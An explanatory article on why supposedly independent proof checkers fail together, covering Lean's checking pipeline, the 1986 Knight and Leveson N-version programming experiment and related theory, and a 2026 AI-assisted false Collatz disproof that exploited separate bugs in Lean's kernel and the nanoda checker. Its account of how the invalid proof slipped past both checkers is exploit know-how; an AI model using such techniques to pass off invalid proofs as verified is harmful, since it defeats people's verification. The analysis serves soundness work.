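# Common-mode failures shared by supposedly independent proof checkers

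## What a proof checker decides, and what several checkers can share

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. One example is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Agda are older, related systems. According to slides on Lean's website, its users have formalized more than 270,000 theorems, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft use it.

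A proof checker is a program that reads a complete formal proof and accepts or rejects it by the rules of a logic. A soundness bug lets a checker accept an invalid proof, often a proof of False, from which every statement follows. The usual safeguard is to run the proof through a second checker by a different author, on the assumption that two people will not make the same mistake. Sometimes both checkers accept the same invalid proof because of something they share, which engineers call a common-mode failure. The risk depends on exactly what the checkers share, which is hard to judge without knowing what a checker does.

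### From source text to verdict

Take a very small theorem, that 2 + 2 = 4. A Lean user can write it on one line:

`theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := by rfl`

Everything between the first colon and `:=` is the statement, and what follows `:=` is an instruction for finding a proof. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean's parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree, and macros then replace convenient notation with more basic syntax. Next, a program called the elaborator translates the result into a much smaller core language. It must supply whatever the user left out, for instance that these numerals stand for natural numbers and that "+" therefore means addition of natural numbers.

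When the elaborator reaches `by rfl`, it runs a tactic, a small program that builds a proof. The tactic produces a proof term, an expression in the core language that records the whole proof. Here the term is little more than "4 equals itself". The statement and the proof term then go to the kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that does the final check.

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, describes how the kernel checks a theorem. The kernel first confirms that the theorem's name is unused and that its statement is well formed, with no dangling variables. It then works out what the proof term proves from the term alone, and accepts the theorem if the result matches the statement.

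With this arrangement, nobody has to trust the earlier stages to find correct proofs. A tactic can be very large and full of errors, but it can only produce a proof term, which the kernel then checks. Bugs in the kernel threaten soundness, but according to The Lean Language Reference, bugs in tactics do not.

When the kernel accepts `two_add_two`, the user knows, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, that it has accepted a proof of the formal statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and in the libraries it imports. The formal statement may still not mean what the reader takes it to mean, and an imported definition may be subtly wrong. An axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, may be false or may contradict the others. Lean has three standard axioms, and a user can list the axioms behind any theorem, but the list does not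 show that they are consistent. The trusted base is everything that must be right for acceptance to mean that the intended theorem has been proved, and it is always larger than the kernel.

When a checker rejects a proof, this does not show that the statement is false, or even that the proof is wrong. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) gives examples in Lean's logic on which the checking procedure would run forever, so a practical checker has to give up at some point. Carneiro's own checker stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, which is enough for the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Wrong rejections tend to come to light because users with correct proofs complain. Wrong acceptances draw no such complaints, which is much of the reason for wanting a second checker.

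### Five ideas from Lean's logic

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has type `Nat`, the type of natural numbers. A proposition such as 2 + 2 = 4 is also a type, and its elements are its proofs. "3 is a natural number" and "this term is a proof of 2 + 2 = 4" are therefore both claims about the type of an expression, and a program that checks types can check both. `False` is a proposition that should have no proofs.

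Two expressions are definitionally equal when the kernel's rules identify them without a separate proof, mostly by unfolding definitions and computing. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number: n + 0 is n, and n + (k + 1) is (n + k) + 1. The first rule makes n + 0 definitionally equal to n. But 0 + n is not definitionally equal to n, because neither rule applies when the second number is a variable. The two are still equal for every n, but proving it takes induction.

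The kernel uses definitional equality to compare what a term proves with what the theorem states. Carneiro regards this comparison as the least standardized part of a checker because the worst case takes an astronomical amount of computation, and implementers depend on heuristics to keep it manageable. The procedure may safely reject two expressions that are definitionally equal, but it must never accept two that are not. Lean also has a rule called proof irrelevance, under which any two proofs of the same proposition are definitionally equal, however different they look.

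A user defines an inductive type by listing its constructors, the ways of building an element. `Nat` has two constructors, zero and the successor of a number already built. From this list the kernel generates a recursor, which provides recursion and induction for the type. Given a result for zero and a step from the result for n to the result for n + 1, the recursor for `Nat` produces a result for every number. It comes with computation rules, and the rule for n + 1 applies the step to n and the result for n. The kernel can go wrong by accepting badly formed declarations, some of which lead to a proof of False, or by generating a recursor whose computation rules disagree with its type.

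`Nat` is also an expression, so it needs a type, which Lean calls `Type 0`. The type of `Type 0` is `Type 1`, and so on. These types are called universes, and each has a level, with `Prop`, the universe of propositions, at the bottom. No universe contains itself, because a type of all types would produce a contradiction similar to Russell's paradox. Levels may contain variables, so that a single definition of "list" works at every level. The kernel must then decide whether two level expressions, such as max(u, v) and max(v, u), are equal for all values of u and v. If a checker treats two different levels as equal, the contradiction becomes possible again.

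A structure packs several fields into one object, and a projection takes a field out. For example, the pair (3, 5) is a structure whose first projection computes to 3. A proposition can also be a structure. A proof that an even number exists packs a number together with evidence that it is even, so one proof might contain 4 and another 6. Proof irrelevance makes the two proofs definitionally equal, so if a projection could take the number out, 4 would equal 6. The kernel must therefore check whether a structure is a proposition before it allows a projection.

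### Why people add a second checker

Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel over its entire release history. Lean 3 also had external checkers, separate programs that re-check proofs made in a proof assistant. Lean 4 was a near-complete rewrite. Its developers kept the C++ kernel but extended it, largely for speed, with fast arithmetic on large numbers, built-in projections and a more liberal form of inductive type. These extensions introduced some soundness bugs. The developers also redesigned the surrounding infrastructure, so the old external checkers stopped working.

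Carneiro argues for writing new checkers because testing is likely to miss soundness bugs. Tests are good at finding frequent, minor faults, but soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never thought of the error and so never wrote a test for it. A second person who implements the same rules may think of it. This is plausible, but whether the second person overlooks different errors is an empirical question.

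Rechecking a proof also helps with a problem unrelated to kernel errors. Lean lets users write metaprograms, code that runs inside the proof assistant and builds declarations, possibly without passing through the usual front end. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's developers, called it "inherently problematic for absolute soundness" that such code runs in the same process as the system. A metaprogram can try to add a theorem that the kernel never checked. Running the same kernel again afterwards, in a separate process, helps catch such a theorem but doesn't help catch a bug in the kernel itself.

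The Lean Language Reference reserves its strictest procedure for high-risk cases, such as proof competitions with large rewards, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. The procedure uses comparator, Lean's tool for untrusted proofs. Comparator compares a submission with a trusted statement and re-checks it outside the process that built it, optionally with a second checker.

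Three checkers matter most in what follows. The official kernel, a C++ program that ships with Lean 4, checks every proof in ordinary use. It depends on Lean's runtime, which manages memory while a Lean program runs, and on the GMP library for arithmetic with large numbers.

nanoda is an external checker in the programming language Rust, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, a page on a site that runs many Lean checkers against a common set of tests, presents it as an independent implementation. It reads exported proofs, and its operator can set which axioms it allows.

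lean4lean is Carneiro's external checker, which he wrote in Lean itself so that he could prove theorems about its code. He derived it directly from the C++ kernel, and in the words of the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* it is "not really an independent implementation".

Carneiro acknowledges that lean4lean and Lean's official C++ kernel do the same things in the same order, and that most of the oddities he found in lean4lean also appear in the C++ kernel. A proof of lean4lean's correctness would therefore be strong evidence for the C++ kernel as well. The resemblance also makes lean4lean less useful as a second opinion, although the two programs do differ. Before lean4lean uses fast arithmetic for addition, it checks that the file's definition of addition obeys the expected equations. The C++ kernel omits that check, on the grounds that only someone who replaced Lean's basic definitions,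 which is an unsupported configuration, could exploit the gap.

### The layers that checkers can share

*Type Checking in Lean 4* represents the use of several checkers as a Venn diagram, with one circle for each checker. The user trusts that the region where all the circles overlap contains no soundness bug. The diagram is good, but it doesn't show how the overlap arises. Checkers can share at least six different things.

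| Layer | What the checkers have in common | How one fault could mislead them all |
|---|---|---|
| Written logic | The rules that each author set out to implement | A rule is unsound, and every faithful checker follows it |
| Code ancestry | Algorithms or data structures that one author took over from another | The copy contains the original's bug |
| Runtime and libraries | Memory management, large-number arithmetic, compilers | A library returns a wrong number to every program that calls it |
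| Export format | The file format in which a finished Lean proof reaches external checkers | The file omits or garbles something that every checker needed |
| Permitted axioms | The list of statements to accept without proof | The list includes an inconsistent axiom |
| Statement and its display | The formal theorem, and the notation in which a person reads it | Every checker is right about a theorem that the reader has misunderstood |

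Shared code has already exposed two Lean checkers to the same bug. lean4lean imported Lean's data type for expressions, which the official C++ kernel also uses, instead of defining its own. Lean stores a compact summary with each expression, including whether any variables remain in it. While trying to prove lean4lean correct, Carneiro found that this summary could overflow. The code detected the overflow and reported an error, but then continued with the value zero instead of stopping, and the checker interpreted zero as "no variables". With the wrong summary, a checker could treat two different universe levels as the same. Lean's developers changed the code after his report. A user who ran lean4lean alongside the official kernel would have had two verdicts that relied on the same summary. Carneiro found the bug because a proof about the code would not go through, not by comparing the checkers'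 verdicts.

Faults in the runtime and libraries affect a different set of checkers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), a set of release notes from August, records a counter in Lean's runtime that could overflow on machines with enough memory. The resulting memory corruption could be used to prove False in the official kernel. nanoda does not use Lean's runtime and was safe. lean4lean is a Lean program, so it was presumably vulnerable too, although the notes do not discuss it. The same release stopped using old versions of the arithmetic library GMP, which could return wrong results in rare cases. A checker with a different arithmetic library would have caught that error too.

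So nanoda adds meaningful independence from the official kernel in code, runtime and arithmetic, but less in the other layers. Both programs implement the same logic. Carneiro proved an older version of that logic consistent relative to standard set theory with some additional assumptions about very large sets, but the proof doesn't apply directly to Lean 4 because of its new features. When both checkers run under comparator, they receive the same exported proof, and the configuration file shown on Reservoir, Lean's package index, has a single list of permitted axioms for the whole check.

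The theorem's statement is the layer where additional checkers help least. A user could read the core expression that the kernel checked, but people "do not generally inspect" it by hand, as Henrik Böving wrote in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2025). They read the theorem in Lean's notation and trust Lean to translate it correctly. Even if ten checkers correctly accept the proof, the reader may still misunderstand what was proved.

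### Failing together, and failing for a shared reason

A joint false acceptance occurs when every checker in a given set accepts the same invalid proof, whatever the cause. A common-mode failure is a joint false acceptance caused by something the checkers share, such as a rule, a piece of code, a library, an input file or an axiom.

Checkers can accept the same invalid proof for unrelated reasons. Suppose the proof depends on treating two unequal expressions as definitionally equal. One checker might let the step through because a counter overflowed, and another because it looked up a stored result under the wrong name. This would happen either by chance or because someone who had studied both programs wrote the proof to exploit both bugs.

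The difference matters when estimating how often two checkers will fail together. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both accept the same invalid proof one time in a million. If a tenth of each checker's failures instead come from a single shared cause that always affects both, that cause alone makes both accept an invalid proof one time in ten thousand, about a hundred times the independent rate. Adding a third checker that shares the cause would not lower that rate, but adding one without it probably would.

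The Lean Language Reference lists a remaining assumption even for the strictest procedure, which is that no implementation bug affects all the checkers at once. Running the checkers on an invalid proof shows that this assumption has failed if they all accept it. In August 2026 Lean's developers reported such a proof, which both the official kernel and nanoda had accepted. To find out whether they failed for a shared reason, somebody has to read the code of both and ask how each author came to leave out the check.

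## The Knight and Leveson experiment on independently written programs

In the 1980s software engineers ran experiments to find out whether people who write the same program separately also make the same mistakes. They were testing N-version programming, with aircraft and reactors in mind rather than proofs. In this technique, N teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All N programs then run on every input, and a voter compares the outputs and passes on the majority result.

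N-version programming borrows the idea of redundancy from hardware. Three copies of a hardware component wear out at different times, so an engineer can multiply their failure probabilities to get a very small chance that all three fail together. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in writing it, and every copy contains that mistake, so N-version programming needs separate teams to write the versions. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the technique's inventors, called it a "fundamental conjecture" that teams working independently would rarely make errors that affect two versions at the same point. The engineer can multiply probabilities again if the versions' failures are statistically independent.

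People were already relying on independently written programs to fail independently. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, list several such systems in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. On the railway around Gothenburg, signals turned red when the outputs of two programs differed. Some advocates also hoped to save money, since each version could be less reliable if the others would outvote it, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Nobody had run an experiment designed to test whether the versions failed independently, so Knight and Leveson ran one.

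### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson gave students at their two universities the specification of a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes, and a set of parameters. It checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, including intermediate results.

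Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project and answered their questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. The specification had caused trouble in an earlier experiment elsewhere, so they had rewritten it to remove the ambiguities. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. Each got a different set, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

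The 27 versions then ran on one million random inputs. A version counted as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the corresponding values of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already undergone several million tests.

Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1 percent. But the failures bunched together:

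| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

In all, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Some joint failures would happen by chance even if the versions failed independently. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, independence implies that the probability of no version failing on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). A similar formula gives the probability that exactly one fails, and subtracting both from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail. With the failure rates observed in the experiment, that comes to about 127 inputs in a million, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reanalyses the data. The observed count was about ten times as high. It was 100.51 standard deviations above the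 expected count, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities, so bad habits picked up in the same lectures are unlikely to explain these faults. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

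For two proof checkers, the most useful number is how often an average pair fails together, which can be calculated from the published tables. An input on which k versions fail counts as a joint failure for k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Summed over the table, this gives 4,550 joint failures across 351 possible pairs, or about 13 per pair in a million inputs. A single version failed about 700 times on average, so joint failure of a pair was about 54 times rarer than failure of a single version. This is a large gain, but it would have been about 1,900-fold if the failures had been independent.

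### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The faults unique to one program tended to be slips. One programmer, for example, forgot to assign a value to a function on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in memory.

The shared faults were more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, because angles between 0 and 180 degrees are equal if their cosines are equal. But near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes as the angle changes, so a program with limited precision can treat the cosines of two different angles as equal. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version.

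Another shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect this arrangement by taking one point as the vertex of an angle and measuring the angle it forms with the other two. The angle is 0 degrees if the vertex is at one end and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The oversight caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another because the surrounding algorithms differed, but the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

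Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the other fault to an incomplete case analysis. They judged that the specification was not to blame for either. Incomplete case analysis is also familiar from bug reports for proof checkers, where forgetting a case typically means leaving out a check.

These two faults make the problem look simpler than it is, since in each case several people made the same mistake. The cosine fault made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times, and many of the joint failures came from mistakes with no obvious connection to each other. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults in more detail and found that apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures. They attributed this to special inputs that are difficult in several parts of the solution at once.

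As a hypothetical example, suppose three radar echoes lie almost on a line. One programmer computes the angle they form and loses precision near 180 degrees. Another computes the radius of the circle through them, which requires dividing by the nearly zero area of the triangle they form. The programs share no code and their bugs are different, but both fail on the same three points.

This makes it hard to establish independence by reading code. Two checkers can have entirely different bugs and still fail on the same proofs, if the proofs that trigger one bug also trigger the other.

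### The critics and the reply

N-version programming had committed supporters, and Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment over several years. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* appeared about five years after the first report. It is angry, and Knight and Leveson chose which passages from their critics to quote, but it answers the criticisms point by point.

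Critics mainly complained that Knight and Leveson had not really tested N-version programming. Avizienis called their method a "casual programming process" with "classroom programmers" and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the versions were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition of the technique. Their versions failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs, compared with 27 percent in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although Knight and Leveson conceded that Kelly's inputs may have been chosen to be hard. They also pointed out that the 200 acceptance tests were not meant to be the programs' only testing, since the students had tested their own work first.

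The critics also claimed to have obtained different results. In a later UCLA experiment, six two-person teams wrote flight-control software in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that the experiment should have measured coincident failures instead of identical faults, because a voter compares outputs. They found no sign in the published papers that anyone had tested for coincident failures. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which left the teams little room to differ. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a study in which a NASA-led group, which included Kelly, wrote 20 versions at four universities by a method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson's reply,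 that study reached the same conclusion as theirs.

Joseph also questioned what should count as a failure. If two versions give different wrong answers, the voter can detect the disagreement, so perhaps only identical wrong answers should count. Knight and Leveson answered that voting is meant to keep a service running despite faults, which is impossible once a majority of the versions fail, even if their wrong answers differ. The objection doesn't apply to proof checkers, because a checker gives only one of two verdicts, so two checkers that are both wrong about the same proof must have given the same verdict.

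The complaint about students is harder to dismiss. All the university experiments used students, and Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates. But lower error rates would not by themselves make the remaining errors independent. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, the program written by an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience had faults whose failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

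Both sides sometimes overlooked how modest the result was. Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures were not independent in this application, and they said that N-version programming might still be worth using. Their data supported this, since groups of three versions under majority voting had an average failure rate of about 0.00004, against 0.0007 for single versions. In their survey *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe this improvement as an order of magnitude but warn that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

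### Why separate authors do not give independent failures

Knight and Leveson's result comes from one experiment about radar. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), written at NASA's Langley Research Center, uses a short piece of probability theory to give a reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

Of all the people who might have written the program, let θ(x) be the fraction whose versions would fail on input x. If one in ten would fail, θ(x) is 0.1. For an easy input, it is close to zero.

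Two authors who are picked at random and have never met are as independent as two authors can be. On a fixed input x, each author's program fails with probability θ(x), whether or not the other's does, so both fail with probability θ(x)².

In use, however, the input varies. Write E for the average over all the inputs that the programs will meet, weighted by how often they occur. One randomly chosen program fails with probability E[θ], and two fail together with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

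E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Someone who assumed independence would calculate only (E[θ])², so the variance is the error in that assumption. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input, meaning that those inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, two programs written independently will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

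Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and each condition holds half the time. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails with probability 0.25. The true figure is half of 0.16 plus half of 0.36, which is 0.26. The difference arises because the coins are tossed under the same conditions, even though neither influences the other.

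The effect can be much larger with programs, because most inputs are easy and a few are hard. Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1 percent of inputs and 0.0001 on the rest.

- One program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.001099, or about one time in 900.
- Under independence, two would fail together with probability 0.001099², or about 1.2 in a million.
- In fact they fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001², or about 100 in a million.

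Joint failure is about 83 times as likely as it would be if the programs failed independently, because both tend to fail on the same hard inputs. If the first program fails, there is a 91 percent chance that the input is hard, and on a hard input the second program fails one time in ten. The second program's chance of failing is therefore about 9 percent when the first has failed, compared with about 0.1 percent overall, even though the programmers had no contact.

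By the same reasoning, if a set of n checkers accepts a proof only when all of them accept it, the chance that all n are wrong is E[θⁿ]. In the example, each checker after the second is still worth adding because it makes a joint failure about ten times rarer, though independence would make it about 900 times rarer. But suppose that every author also gets the same one input in a million wrong, perhaps because the specification is wrong there. For that input θ is 1, so θⁿ is also 1, and any number of checkers would all fail on at least one input in a million.

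Eckhardt and Lee worked out similar figures for majority voting. In one of their hypothetical populations, single programs fail twice in 10,000 inputs, and the designer wants a system that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but with the assumed spread of difficulty it takes seventeen. Adding versions can even make majority voting less reliable, because on an input where more than half of all programs in the population would fail, a larger vote is more likely to give the wrong answer. If every checker must accept a proof, however, adding a checker can never make a joint false acceptance more likely, although the new checker may reject good proofs.

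The theory is hard to apply because nobody knows θ, and estimating it for a single input would take a great many independently written programs. Its results are also averages over all the programs that people might have written, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Two given programs might even fail on entirely separate sets of inputs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the reliability of the pair they have and cannot calculate it by multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities.

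### When a different method helps

In the theory as described so far, both authors come from the same population. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to programs written by different methods, for instance in different languages or with different algorithms. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. The probability that a random program of each kind fails on a random input then becomes

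E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the numbers are the same as before, but a different 1 percent of inputs is hard for method A than for method B. Each program is still as reliable on its own as before, but the two fail together only about 0.2 times in a million, a sixth of the rate under independence and nearly 500 times less often than when the hard inputs were the same.

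It is doubtful whether this is realistic. Littlewood and colleagues report in their survey that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation when they applied their formula to the data from the Knight and Leveson experiment. Littlewood and Miller did find a negative correlation in data from another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that example "rather a contrived one". They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They do think that different methods will usually have somewhat different difficulty functions, so deliberately using different methods should work better than only writing the programs separately. But if the second method is much less reliable, the pair can be worse than two programs written by the better method, even when the methods are very different.

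A recent experiment suggests that using different programming languages may do very little to make programs fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 AI models and asked each for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

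Shape of Code counts 426 inputs that defeated two or more of the Pascal programs, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. If these counts and the total of 429 come from the same test run, at least 416 inputs defeated two or more programs in each of the three languages. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which does not change with the programming language.

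Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from about 387 for single programs to about 131, and more than two thirds of the groups never failed. The average improved only threefold, compared with roughly seventeenfold for the students' programs in 1986. The comparison is rough because the populations differ and a few bad clusters can dominate an average. Still, it gives some reason for caution about asking AI systems to write a dozen new proof checkers.

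### From launch decisions to proofs

The argument about difficulty applies almost unchanged to proof checkers. It requires only that the checkers share a task and that some inputs be harder to handle than others. Both conditions surely hold for a logic like Lean's. Applying a function to an argument is easy to check, while universe levels and projections out of propositions involve special cases that an author can forget. An author who has never seen another checker's code still has to handle the same special cases. nanoda's independence in code and runtime makes some joint failures less likely, but does not by itself justify multiplying its failure rate by that of the official kernel.

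In a launch decision, wrongly launching and wrongly holding back matter about equally, and the experimenters counted any wrong value as a failure. With proofs, a wrong rejection wastes somebody's afternoon, while a wrong acceptance may put a false theorem into a library, so it makes sense to accept a proof only if every checker does, much as the Gothenburg signals turned red at any disagreement. The 1986 failure rates mix both kinds of error, so they are not estimates of how often checkers wrongly accept proofs.

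The biggest difference is where the inputs come from. Every probability in this section is an average over inputs drawn at random, regardless of which ones the programs get wrong. That describes ordinary mathematical work tolerably well, but someone looking for a proof that the checkers wrongly accept can go straight to the hard cases. In the worked example, two programs failed together about once in 10,000 inputs. If every input came from the hard 1 percent, they would fail together once in 100. Someone who can keep trying needs to find only one input on which both fail, however rare it is.

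Checkers also keep changing after their release, whereas the students' programs were frozen. Checker developers fix bugs, read each other's bug reports and run common test suites, which the 1986 design deliberately avoided. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a paper from City University in London, describes a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. A test that catches a forgotten case in every checker improves them all, but the remaining faults are the ones nobody thought to test for, and the checkers may well share them.

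Knight and Leveson compared a million results from each version with those of a reference program, which they called the gold program. No such reference exists for proof checkers, and known soundness bugs are so few that a failure rate would be mostly guesswork. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at very high reliability no experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently, because the failures are too rare to count. For proof checkers, better evidence comes from examining each known failure to find out what the checker's author missed.

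## The false Collatz disproof of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a repository of Lean code that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century, and extensive testing has found no exception.

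Kumar had produced the disproof with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, the word that Lean users write in place of a missing proof, and the contradiction inside it used no axioms. Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, an external checker written in Rust, both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug in each program.

Leonardo de Moura later published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the discussion site Tildes. De Moura describes the two bugs as unrelated. If he is right, two separately written checkers accepted the same invalid proof because of different mistakes.

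### From the repository to the patch

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's repository to a small proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers. Since every statement follows from False, anyone could have used the same bug to prove the Collatz conjecture as easily as its negation. The developers had a fix ready one hour after the report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, reviewed the fix and suggested improvements.

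The corrected version came out the same day. Its release notes, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), credit Kumar with the discovery and warn that the bug could be exploited even against comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs. VulnCheck's security advisory, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as vulnerable.

Kumar had a business reason for choosing such a famous problem. He co-authored Candle, a formally verified proof checker that his new company uses. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a LessWrong post by formal-methods practitioners Max and Thomas, he used the Lean bug "cheekily" as part of the company's launch. Max adds that any reviewer of the proof, including the AI model Claude, could tell that the proof was a cheat.

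People found the error without help from either checker's verdict. The subject probably made it easier to catch, since a claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture makes mathematicians suspicious. A false lemma in a long, otherwise ordinary proof would have attracted much less attention.

### The argument that the official kernel never saw

The official kernel's bug concerned nested inductive types. A type is nested when one of its constructors uses the type inside another type. In a 2024 discussion Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, gave a small example:

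```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

This declaration builds a tree from a list of smaller trees. To generate a recursor for it, the kernel has to handle trees and lists of trees together. It can do this by replacing `List Tree` with a new auxiliary type, `ListTree`, a list that can hold only trees. `ListTree` has two constructors, one for the empty list and one that puts a tree in front of an existing list. The constructor `node` then takes a `ListTree`, and the two types refer to each other.

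Lean's kernel made this replacement itself, for internal use, and then put the original type back. Breitner had believed that the front end made the replacement and passed the kernel only the simpler pair of types, but when he looked at the recursor for `Tree`, it contained `List Tree`.

Problems arise when the surrounding type has a parameter that it does not use, which programmers call a phantom parameter. For example, `Box α n` holds one element of type α and is labeled with a number n, but no constructor of `Box` uses n. If a constructor of `Tree` uses `Box Tree 7`, the auxiliary type is a box that holds a tree, without the 7.

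The official kernel checked the auxiliary type but not the expression it had replaced, so whatever stood in the position of the 7 was never type-checked. An expression there could break the typing rules and still end up in a declaration that the kernel had accepted. The rest of the kernel relies on accepted declarations being well typed, so one such expression was enough to prove False.

Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug by accident, because the elaborator checks the argument before the kernel receives the declaration. Thomas reports that writing Kumar's bad declaration as source code immediately produces an error. Kumar's code used a metaprogram to send the declaration directly to the kernel, bypassing the elaborator. Lean users had been relying on the elaborator for this one check without knowing it.

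### The name that nanoda did not compare

nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote, did check the argument that the official kernel skipped. Its bug was in the handling of projections. In Lean's core language a projection records the name of a structure, the position of a field, and the value from which to take it. A checker has to confirm that the value really belongs to the named structure. The older nanoda left out that comparison.

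Suppose one structure has a number as its first field, and another has a truth value. An expression might name the first structure but supply a value of the second. A checker that skips the comparison can then treat a truth value as a number. Programmers call this type confusion, and in a proof checker it can lead to a contradiction.

A simplified picture of the two bugs has three cases:

| Error in the proof | Official kernel before 28 July | nanoda before its fix |
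|---|---|---|
| A projection names the wrong structure, in an ordinary position | Rejects | Accepts |
| An expression has some other type error, in an unused parameter of a nested type | Accepts | Rejects |
| A projection names the wrong structure, in an unused parameter of a nested type | Accepts | Accepts |

Kumar's proof was an example of the case in the last row. The official kernel did not check that position, and nanoda checked it but did not detect the error.

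Two soundness bugs do not usually combine this easily. An attacker cannot put two fake proofs into one file, one for each checker, because each checker would reject the proof meant for the other. Both checkers must accept the same invalid step. This was possible because the official kernel's bug let one position in the proof hold any kind of error, so the attacker only needed a badly typed expression that the external checker would accept. As the Lean FRO notes, "by the nature of this bug" a proof could exploit it together with unrelated bugs in an external checker. The projection bug happened to be available, but another might have worked as well.

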